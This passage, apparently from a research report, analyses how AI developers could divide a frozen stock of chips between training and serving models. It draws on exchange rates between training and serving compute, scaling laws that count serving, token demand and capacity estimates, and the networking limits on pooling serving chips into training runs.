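βT = αI, and so T/(T + I) = α/(α + β).

Both terms of C(*t*) curve upwards, so this point is a minimum and there is only one.

Erdil's example has a total of 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10²³ operations), and one order of magnitude of training compute can replace two of serving compute (β = 1, α = 2). Training should then get two-thirds of the total. A developer that starts with an equal split of 150 and 150 can raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189, and cut serving by 0.2, to about 95. Users notice no difference, and the total falls to about 283. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for serving, the same change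 gives 252 and 63, and the total rises to 315. The opposite change also raises the total.

The equal split in this example wastes only about 6% of the compute. When α and β are equal, an equal split is best, and a developer that gives 75% to one side needs 15% more compute than necessary, while one that gives 90% needs 67% more. Moderate errors therefore waste much less compute than extreme ones. A division as lopsided as ten to one would be best only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and Erdil finds no evidence for rates that extreme.

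The rule also works in chip-hours. Serving usually performs fewer useful operations per chip-hour than training does, but if that difference is constant, it changes only the size of T or I, not the exchange rate. A developer with a fixed number of chips can therefore apply the shares directly to its chips.

Applying the rule to the measured rates gives the following shares. The first four rows use the ranges from Villalobos and Atkinson, and the last two use estimates from Ord.

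| Exchange | Training, orders of magnitude (β) | Serving, orders of magnitude (α) | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, costly checking | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Pre-training against more compute at serving | 2 | 3 | 60% |
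| Reinforcement learning against longer reasoning | 4 | 2 | 33% |

All the shares fall between a third and two-thirds, which is what Erdil means by rough parity. They are only a guide, because the rule depends on the rate at the developer's current position and each rate used here is an average over a wide range.

A developer that uses both pre-training and reinforcement learning must divide its compute among those two and serving. If the last two rows of the table hold independently of each other, the same reasoning gives half to pre-training, a sixth to reinforcement learning and a third to serving. The rates probably aren't constant, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found, in experiments with small models, that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows.

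According to Erdil, the rule is most likely to fail when a developer has made every available exchange that saves serving compute and still spends most of its chips on serving. The rule also assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use a model.

### Scaling laws that count serving

A scaling law predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The Chinchilla rule uses such a law to choose a model's size, but counts only the compute used for training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same law and also counts the compute used for serving. For a given model quality and number of tokens served, it calculates the model size that minimizes the total.

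In one published example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead reduces total computation by 17%. The published figures imply that training rises from about 4.8 × 10²² to 5.5 × 10²² operations and serving falls from about 5.2 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²², so training's share of the total rises from about half to about two-thirds.

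The first steps of overtraining are therefore the most efficient. Here, 15% more training compute nearly halves the compute needed for serving, a far better rate than the average for overtraining in the table above. Each further saving takes more training compute, so developers that already overtrain their models heavily, as most now do, have less to gain from overtraining further.

Counting operations can greatly understate the saving. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% utilisation in training and 1% when writing answers. To match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and serve 2 trillion tokens, a model that follows the Chinchilla rule needs only 1.3% more operations than the model that minimises operations, but costs 36% more than the model that minimises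 cost.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" reports training 47 models, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, to see whether adding data eventually stops helping. The models kept improving, but more slowly than predicted by a law fitted to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters. Calculations based on such a law will therefore recommend training on somewhat too much data.

Overtraining pays only if the model serves enough tokens. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives the break-even point as

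Break-even tokens = extra cost of training ÷ saving per token served

In the 13-billion example, the smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10²² more operations to train but saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations on each token served, so it reduces total computation after about 600 billion tokens. A freeze that kept models in service longer would make that total easier to reach. If demand is uncertain, the expected saving can be calculated from the average forecast alone, but *Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that the chance of any saving depends on the whole range of possible demand.

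These calculations assume that a model answers each question once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Stanford, adds repeated attempts. Its Train-to-Test laws predict performance from the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of attempts *k*. It sets one limit on training compute, 6ND, and another on serving compute, 2N*k*. Halving the size of the model allows twice as many attempts with the same serving compute.

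The laws were fitted to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters and tested on eight simple tasks. Overtrained models won on all eight. On a set of simple reasoning questions, the best overtrained model, with 37 million parameters, found the right answer 57.9% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the best model trained by the Chinchilla rule, which had 901 million. The serving budget in that test allowed the small model 27 attempts and the large one only about one. Overtrained models kept their advantage after further training on specific tasks, although the recommended degree of overtraining fell somewhat.

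The result may not apply to frontier models. The training budget in these comparisons was 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 20 million times smaller than Grok 4's. The scores also count a question as answered correctly if any attempt is right, which assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer without any effort. And because training and serving have separate limits, the laws don't show how a developer should divide its chips, only which model to train once it has divided them.

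*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) treats training and serving as one budget, in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. The best policy is to add training until a little more of it helps as much as a few more attempts at a problem would. When training also makes each extra attempt more useful, by leaving fewer problems that the AI model almost never solves, the best division moves further towards training.

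### The problem for a frozen stock

Erdil's rule finds the fewest chips that will provide a given quality of service. In a freeze the number of chips is fixed and the developer wants as much as possible from them. The answer turns out to be the same. In an essay on returns to scale, Epoch AI assumes that doubling the serving compute doubles the output, and that one order of magnitude of training replaces *c* orders of serving. Output is then proportional to

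I × T^*c*

If the total of T and I is fixed, output is highest when training gets *c*/(1 + *c*) of it. Since *c* is α/β, this is the same as Erdil's share. Epoch AI thinks *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

But the formula leaves out time. A chip that serves users earns money now, while a chip used for training earns nothing until the developer releases the model. The developer should move chips to training until the last chip moved adds as much future revenue there as it now earns in serving. This is the standard economic condition for dividing a scarce resource. The following example applies it to a fixed stock of chips, which is an inference from Epoch AI's formula, and uses invented dollar amounts.

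A developer has 50,000 chips serving users and 50,000 on a six-month training run. It considers moving 1,000 chips from serving to the run. The run would be 2% larger, so with *c* = 1 each chip serving the new model would produce 2% more. If 50,000 chips serve that model, the gain equals 1,000 extra serving chips for as long as the model lasts. An extra serving chip earns $10,000 in six months if customers are waiting, but $3,000 if nobody is waiting, because it can then do only discounted work.

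| Life of the new model | Customers waiting | Revenue lost during training | Revenue gained afterwards | Better use of the 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Now and later | $10 million | $5 million | Serving |
| 6 months | Now and later | $10 million | $10 million | Equal |
| 12 months | Now and later | $10 million | $20 million | Training |
| 12 months | Now only | $10 million | $6 million | Serving |
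| 6 months | Later only | $3 million | $10 million | Training |
| 6 months | Never | $3 million | $3 million | Equal |

The life of the model matters because the developer trains it once and benefits until it is replaced. A queue of customers increases the value lost when chips are moved from serving to training, but if the queue is still there when the new model arrives, it increases the value of the extra output by the same amount. Unmet demand therefore changes the best division only if it grows or shrinks in the meantime. A developer that expects its queue to lengthen, which growing use of agents might cause, has a reason to train more now.

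The same reasoning gives a general formula for the best division:

Training chips ÷ chips serving the new model = *c* × (life ÷ training time) × (later value of a serving chip ÷ present value)

With a twelve-month life and customers waiting throughout, the developer in the economic model would put all 100,000 chips into the training run and serve nobody for six months. This absurd result comes from assuming that every customer is equally valuable. In practice, the developer would drop its least valuable work first, so the present value of each chip still serving customers would rise, and the developer would stop moving chips to training much earlier.

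If the chip stock stayed fixed for a long time, a developer might settle into a cycle in which each model serves users until its successor finishes training. A model's service life would then equal the time needed to train one. If the value of a serving chip also held steady and *c* were 1, the formula would again give an equal split between serving and training.

### Which way a freeze would push

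The main argument for more training is that a better model gets more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI's formula and some measurements support this. According to Epoch AI, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and a newer one needed about 5 million that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline comes from better chips and would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The rest comes from software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as progress that lets a developer do more with the same compute.

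This alone does not show that a developer with no new chips should train more. The exchange rate *c* does not rise just because the supply of chips has stopped, but the later value of a serving chip may rise if demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't.

A freeze also removes one reason to train. A developer whose fleet quadruples every year will have twice as many chips in six months, so an improvement in its next model will apply to twice as much serving. With a frozen fleet, the same improvement is worth about half as much. This is also an inference from the formula.

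The usual argument for using more chips to serve users is that a freeze would also slow competitors. Developers replace their models quickly because rivals soon overtake them. In a freeze, rivals couldn't enlarge their training runs fivefold a year either, so a current model would probably keep its customers for longer. Its developer could then put off replacing it and leave more chips serving users. There are records of how quickly developers have replaced models so far, but nobody has observed how a freeze would change that pace.

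One weakness of this argument is that if models last longer, the next one will too, and the table shows that a longer life makes training a model more worthwhile. A developer would have less need to hurry but would gain more from a good model.

The other weakness is that rivals can catch up without more chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a central estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about sixtyfold a year, or by half every two months. This figure is an average that depends on subjective weights. At that pace, a rival with a tenth of the leader's training compute would match the leader's present model in about seven months. Progress would probably be slower in a freeze, because the estimate comes from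 years in which developers had more chips for experiments every year.

A freeze on the stock of AI chips would probably favour training if demand kept growing quickly. The next model would last longer and each serving chip would become more valuable, and together these effects could outweigh the loss of growth in the chip fleet. If demand levelled off, the case for training would be much weaker. No measurement settles this, because it depends on how fast demand and rivals' methods would change under a freeze, which has never happened.

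The best division for a company may also differ from the best for a country. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could affect the economy, finds the split between training and serving that an imaginary planner would choose to maximize everyone's consumption over time. If a better model merely moves customers from one developer to another, the developer that wins them gains a lot but the planner gains nothing. Rivalry can therefore lead companies to train more than the planner would. But companies also ignore what others learn from their research, which pushes them to train less.

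### Rough parity and real spending

Erdil's analysis began with the observation that training a leading model and serving users for a year seemed, by coincidence, to take similar amounts of compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A leading model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each took three times as much compute as a generated token, so training was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens. The comparison assumes that the model in training and the models serving users were of similar size.

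OpenAI's spending fits the rule less clearly. In 2024, final training runs made up about a fifth of its combined spending on final runs and serving. Counting all research compute as training raises the share to 74%. The rule's range of a third to two-thirds lies between these figures. The 2025 split was close to even, and so within the range, only if every experiment counts as training.

Experiments don't fit on either side of the rule, because the exchange rates describe what happens when a developer uses the same methods to train a larger model or to train for longer. Developers run experiments to find better methods, and the results can improve every later model, including ones they won't start training for another year.

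One could add experiments to Epoch AI's formula as a third factor, E^*d*, where E is the compute spent on them and *d* measures how much they help. The best shares for serving, final runs and experiments would then be in the ratio 1 : *c* : *d*. For OpenAI's 2024 spending to have been the best division, *c* would have to be about 0.3 and *d* about 2.5. That value of *c* is below the lowest rate in the table of exchanges, 0.5. OpenAI may have spent too little on its final runs, or it may have been paying for experiments whose benefits would come in later years. The spending figures fit either explanation, so they can't confirm or refute the rule.

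The value of experiments in a freeze is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that help models of every size from methods whose benefits depend on large amounts of compute. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range, already sped up the training of small networks in 2016 and is still common. A developer could look for more methods like it in small experiments and leave most of its chips for the final run, but finding methods that work only at large scale would require the same large blocks of chips as the run itself.

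## How reasoning models and agents raise the demand for serving

The number of chips a developer needs for serving depends on how many requests arrive and how much chip time each takes. Reasoning models and agents have raised both. An agent fixing a bug may send a model dozens of requests where a person would have sent one, and each can contain far more text.

### How a request uses a chip

The figures here come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which follows requests through a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips working as one unit. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot that anyone can download. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token.

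The rack first processes all the input tokens in parallel, a stage called prefill. For a request with 8,000 input tokens, the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond. The rack must also move the parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, but it does this only once for all the requests it handles together. With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds and moving the parameters still takes about 0.9, so arithmetic speed limits this stage.

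As the rack processes the input, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. These stored results are called the KV cache, which takes up 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens with Kimi K2.6.

The rack then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding, because each token depends on the ones before it. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the rack has to read both the parameters and the cache in full for every token. With 100 requests in progress, the reading takes about 0.92 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic about 0.05, so the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, therefore limits decoding.

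Developers reduce the waste by handling many requests at once, since one read of the parameters then produces a token for each of them. They also use the idle circuits to process the inputs of new requests. In theory, the rack can generate about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 requests in progress and about 670,000 with 870. At that point the arithmetic circuits are fully busy, and adding more requests only makes each user wait longer. In speculative decoding, another common technique, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This typically raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

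### Long answers and long contexts

Reasoning models lengthen the writing stage. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher and wrote up to 30 times as much. Ord estimated that it would have gained only 6 points if it had written no more than the earlier model, and that the other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from longer reasoning. The same method gave 63% on science questions and 92% on a mathematics competition, though the last figure relies on a straight-line fit near one end of the 0–100% scale. All three estimates come from a single pair of models.

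An answer 30 times as long takes more than 30 times as much reading from memory, because the cache grows as the model writes. Suppose a model answers an 8,000-token question with 30,000 tokens instead of 1,000. The cache then averages 23,000 tokens instead of 8,500, and the rack reads it 30 times as often, so it reads about 80 times as much cache in total.

Agents mainly lengthen the input. A coding agent has to keep track of the files it has opened, the results of its tests and its own earlier steps. In a benchmark that Nvidia describes, requests from coding agents range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. At 128,000 tokens, the Kimi cache for one conversation takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. The model also compares each input token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input quadruples the arithmetic for those comparisons.

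Much of this text is the same from one request to the next, so a developer can keep the cache and process only the new tokens. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, come from cached prompts. Reusing the cache saves computation but takes up memory. Once the model's parameters are loaded, a GB200 rack has room for the caches of about 2,900 conversations of 128,000 tokens each. Each cache stays in memory even while the agent waits for a test to finish, unless the developer moves it to slower storage.

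### How many tokens the world's chips could write

Epoch AI used this account of reading and writing to estimate how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips could write. It assumed that the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 all served Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens a second for each user. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Real chips fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI calibrated the model on 111 benchmark runs from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

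| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Chip time per request (short request = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 1 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 3 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 40 |

The longest requests contain 16 times as much input as the shortest but take 40 times as much chip time. A developer whose customers switched from short questions to long agent tasks would need far more chips to serve the same number of requests.

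The 500 million figure is probably too low for agents that reuse their cache, because Epoch AI treats each request as new and counts the work of processing all 128,000 tokens. If the cache were already in memory, the main limit would be the time needed to read it for each output token. At 30% of rated bandwidth, this would allow about 1.9 billion tokens a second, and speculative decoding could raise that further. The calibration runs also used fixed-length requests. Nvidia says the benchmark's makers have since put this kind of test into "maintenance mode" because it represents agent traffic poorly.

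Other assumptions make the estimates too high. Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the leading commercial models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as the price for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce, which would reduce all three capacity figures to about a quarter. The estimates also leave no chips for research, although the leading developers use about half or more of their compute for it. The largest calibration runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the figure of 400,000 tokens a second is an extrapolation.

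### What the measures of demand can show

Nobody publishes figures for token demand, so Epoch AI estimated it from three proxies. It concluded that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year, while capacity was growing about 3.4-fold.

Google said in May 2026 that it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second. That count very likely includes input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be generating about 130 million output tokens a second, less than 1% of the capacity for short requests. Many of these tokens are probably in search summaries, which a small model can write, so the total is a poor guide to how many chips Google needs.

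Google's total also grew less than tenfold over the year. The company had reported 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, according to the figures Heffernan collected, so the increase was about 6.7-fold. The year before, the total had grown about fiftyfold. From late October 2025 to May 2026, it grew at a rate of only about fivefold a year.

The second proxy is the newsletter Exponential View's estimate that the whole industry processes 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, a number growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI notes that the chips could handle this many tokens if requests were short or of medium length. The comparison overstates demand, because the 5 billion probably includes input, while the capacity figures count only output. At the input-to-output ratios in Epoch AI's model, the industry would be generating about 560 million output tokens a second if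 every request were short, and about 39 million if every request were long. Each figure is less than a tenth of the chips' capacity for requests of that length.

Anthropic nevertheless says it has too few chips to meet demand. The larger size of commercial models and the chips used for research explain part of the difference, and busy hours probably explain more. A count of tokens processed also leaves out the requests that a developer turned away, so it can't measure unmet demand.

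Epoch AI's third proxy is use by software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if they averaged 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all those daily users used as many tokens as Meta's employees, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. If they spent Apple's full allowance, they would need about 4 billion.

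This calculation measures potential demand, since engineers may not spend their full allowance. The upper end is hard to believe, because 14 million engineers spending $300 every working day would cost their employers about $1 trillion a year. The calculation also contains no growth rate, so it can't support the tenfold figure.

There is better evidence that agents' share of demand is growing. Heffernan reports an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Their traffic has grown 37-fold since early February 2026, while traffic from people has grown fivefold. Menlo Ventures owns part of OpenRouter, and OpenRouter is only one of the channels through which models are used. Since most of the agents' tokens are cached input, the chip time they use has probably grown less than their token count.

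Developers' own staff add to the demand. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, but the growth means research now competes with customers for serving chips as well as for training chips.

### How fast capacity has grown

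The 3.4-fold growth in capacity refers to the trend in the arithmetic speed of the world's chips. Their memory bandwidth grows faster, about 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic speed is the limit in the long run.

The capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in the year ending in the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while the capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI measured agent capacity separately in November 2026, as the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes. The measure assumes requests with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones.

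The gap between 4.6-fold growth and the 6.7-fold growth in Google's tokens over nearly the same period is much smaller than the gap between 3.4-fold and tenfold. Demand may therefore be outgrowing capacity by less than the May comparison suggested, although Google's traffic does not come mainly from agents. The measure describes what the hardware could do and ignores software. When Epoch AI checked it by running another model, Kimi K3, on a GB300, the output was only about half of what the measure predicted.

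Most of the increase came from one change of chip generation. A GB300 has eight times the agent-serving capacity of the older H200. Epoch AI expects the next generation, Nvidia's VR200, to have about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. The industry is also moving towards chips specialised for serving, such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) links this shift to the expected growth of agents. A freeze would end both the gains from new generations and the shift to specialised chips.

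It would also make the choice of chips for a training run more important. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73% of the world's agent-serving capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Training on other chips would therefore take away, on average, a little over a third as much agent-serving capacity as doing the same amount of arithmetic on Blackwells. A developer with both kinds would prefer to train on its older chips, if those chips could work together efficiently.

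### Does the burden last?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long serving will stay expensive because of reasoning models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord points out that a developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning every time somebody asks a question. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training, but their best results required about 30 times as much serving compute per answer.

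More reinforcement learning can shorten the reasoning a model needs. Ord estimates that increasing it tenfold improves a model as much as letting it use three times as many tokens, so a developer could serve the same quality with a third of the tokens. While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, this took little extra compute. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pre-training increased total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI had reached that point and that its main competitors were not far behind. If he is right, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could no longer reduce the compute it needs for serving with so little extra training.

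Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given task falls quickly after a model first manages it. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning. They can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose the first AI able to do a complex job costs $50,000 each time. At the fastest rate of decline Epoch AI considers plausible, tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

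Costs fell even faster in a later estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch AI found in 2026 that the cost of answering a question from a difficult science test, at a fixed level of accuracy, had fallen about 13-fold a year. But this estimate relies on one multiple-choice test. Epoch AI warned in its reply to Ord that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the true fall in costs may be slower.

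The two positions are largely compatible. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the developer has to pay for them on every use. Ord describes the cost of the best results available at the time, while Epoch AI describes the cost of results that were the best a year or two earlier. Which one matters more to a developer depends on its customers. Serving them becomes cheaper if they want the same kind of essay checked every year, but the bill may never fall if they move on to longer programming tasks whenever a new model can manage them. The rapid growth of agents suggests that many customers are moving on to longer tasks.

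Epoch AI's argument would be weaker in a freeze, because better chips account for part of the fall in costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper from MIT, attributes the five- to tenfold yearly fall in prices to economic forces as well as to better hardware and algorithms. In a freeze, scarcity would probably push prices up. Only better algorithms would continue to lower them, and their contribution is hard to isolate. The paper's method gave broadly similar but much noisier results on three other benchmarks.

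Installed chips can still gain a lot from new software. Improvements to one of Nvidia's software libraries raised the performance of GB200s up to fivefold in four months on work that needs fast responses, according to IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). This figure is Nvidia's own and describes the best case on a fairly new chip. The easiest improvements usually come first, so a stock of chips that had been fixed for several years would probably gain less.

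### A freeze with growing demand

Suppose a developer has 50,000 serving chips, just enough for its customers on the day supply stops. Suppose also that each year after that, software triples the number of tasks a chip can do. This assumed rate is slower than the five- to tenfold fall in prices because hardware no longer contributes. The table shows how many chips the developer would need if its prices stayed the same.

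| Growth in tasks per year | Software gain per year | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3× | 167,000 | 556,000 |
| 6.7× | 3× | 112,000 | 249,000 |
| 6.7× | 5× | 67,000 | 90,000 |
| 3× | 3× | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2× | 3× | 33,000 | 22,000 |

In the first row, the developer can serve only 30% of requests after a year, and moving 5,000 chips to a training run would reduce this to 27%. The developer would already have dropped its least valuable requests, so the ones it gave up for training would be worth more than those it would have given up a year earlier. In the last row, it has 17,000 spare chips after a year and could move 5,000 of them without losing any customers.

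The first three rows show growth in tokens, which can differ a lot from growth in the number of tasks. An agent that rereads its files uses more tokens without doing more work for the customer, while a more concise model does the same work with fewer tokens.

Prices would also change. A developer with too few chips would charge more, and one with spare chips would charge less, which would attract new customers. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Let *a* be the yearly growth in tasks at unchanged prices, *s* the software gain and *e* the elasticity. If the chips stay fully used, customers must end up buying *s* times as many tasks as before. The price per task then has to change by a factor of (*a*/*s*)^(1/*e*). Each chip does *s* times as many tasks at that price, so

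Change in the value of a serving chip = *s* × (*a*/*s*)^(1/*e*)

This applies ordinary supply and demand to a fixed stock of chips and treats *e* as constant. When *e* is 1, the value of a chip rises by a factor of exactly *a*, regardless of software improvements. If demand grew tenfold over a year, each chip would be worth ten times as much.

When *e* is above 1, better software raises the opportunity cost of training, because cheaper tasks attract so many new buyers that each chip earns more. If demand doubles, software efficiency triples and the elasticity is 2, a serving chip would be worth about 2.4 times as much after a year, even though the table shows spare chips in that case. Software gains reduce the value of a serving chip only if customers respond weakly to lower prices and demand grows slowly. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no growth in demand, tripling software efficiency would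 cut a chip's value to a third.

The tenfold growth in tokens is hard to interpret because prices were falling quickly at the same time and nobody has a good estimate of *e* for AI services. If the price of a task fell fivefold and *e* was 1, the lower price alone would have increased purchases fivefold, and demand at unchanged prices would only have doubled. A freeze would slow or reverse the fall in prices, so extrapolating the tenfold trend would overstate the shortage.

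If the value of serving chips kept rising, delaying a training run would make it much more expensive. With an elasticity of 1 and demand growing tenfold a year, a run started a year after the supply of new chips stopped would cost ten times as much in lost revenue as the same run started on the first day. A developer that expected such growth would have good reason to train early, when diverting chips from customers would lose less revenue.

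## Whether chips that serve users can join one training run

A chip that serves users may be hard to add to a training run because it is a thousand kilometres away, is a different make from the run's other chips, or is controlled by a cloud company. This report has so far ignored these obstacles and counted every chip moved from serving users as a chip gained for training. The obstacles are much easier to overcome for some kinds of training than for others.

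### What a large run needs

In pre-training, all the chips work on one model at once. Each group of chips takes a share of a batch of text and calculates from it how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results so that every copy of the model is identical before the next batch starts. Chips that hold different parts of the model also have to pass intermediate results to each other during a batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update each other several times a second.

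The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model to show how much data this involves. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) says that the cluster had 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. Stratechery quotes a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, so the run would have taken about 57 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the run had about 235,000 updates, which works out to one every 21 seconds.

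For each update, a site would have to send a full set of changes and receive the combined set. At 32-bit precision, that comes to about 43 trillion bits. On a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second, each exchange would take eight days and the whole run 5,000 years. Two sites would need a link that carries about 2 trillion bits a second to finish an exchange within 21 seconds.

Serving needs much smaller groups of chips than training does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that 16 H100s are enough to serve R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of the same size. DeepSeek itself uses larger groups, with 32 chips for processing inputs and 144 for writing answers, according to its own account as reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. But no group has to synchronize with all the others.

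Distance also matters less for serving users than for training. *WANSpec* (2026) measured how long Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, took to produce its first token from Amazon data centres in different regions. Sometimes a data centre on another continent responded sooner than the local one, most likely because the local one had a longer queue.

A training run also needs its chips for weeks or months. If a tightly linked run loses a server, the other chips usually have to stop until the job restarts from its last saved copy, while a serving group that loses a server turns away some requests for a few minutes.

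Adding chips to a run increases the data they have to move every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, runs of more than 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months would be inefficient. That is about 40 times as large as Grok 4's run, so a developer moving chips from serving to training during a freeze would probably meet other obstacles first.

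### Different makes and different owners

Companies used to buy weaker chips for serving. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, mainly used Nvidia V100s for training and T4s for serving. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treated three T4 servers as equivalent to one V100 server in a test where the T4s had half the memory of the V100s.

Newer serving chips are far more useful for training. DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on H800s, the same type of chip it had used to train V3. Nvidia's GB200 rack, which the company promotes for serving models like R1, links 72 chips at up to 1,800 gigabytes a second. But a run of tens of thousands of chips also needs fast links between racks. A data centre intended only for serving can use a cheaper network, and developers don't publish how many of their data centres have such a network. Chips specialised for one stage of serving would presumably be even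 harder to use for training.

Adding chips to a training run can slow it down if the new chips are slower than the others. Suppose a run uses 1,000 GB200s, which count as 2,530 H100-equivalents, and the developer adds 1,000 H100s. If every chip gets the same amount of work per batch, the GB200s have to wait for the H100s, and the run goes only as fast as it would on 2,000 H100s, which is about a fifth slower than before.

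Giving each chip work in proportion to its speed avoids much of the waiting but is hard to do well. In one simulation, Li and colleagues assumed that jobs on mixed chips reach at most 70% of the ideal speed. At 70%, the mixed run would achieve 2,471 H100-equivalents, still slightly less than the GB200s alone, and mixing would help only if the added chips increased the run's rated speed by more than 43%. The 70% figure is for small jobs on old chips, and a large developer with months to work on the problem could probably do better.

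This loss disappears if the two kinds of chip do separate jobs. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system that served a model on H100s and used AMD's older MI250s to train the small draft model that predicts its tokens. The two groups of chips shared only storage, so it didn't matter that different companies made them. Training a draft model is an easy case because it takes only a few chips.

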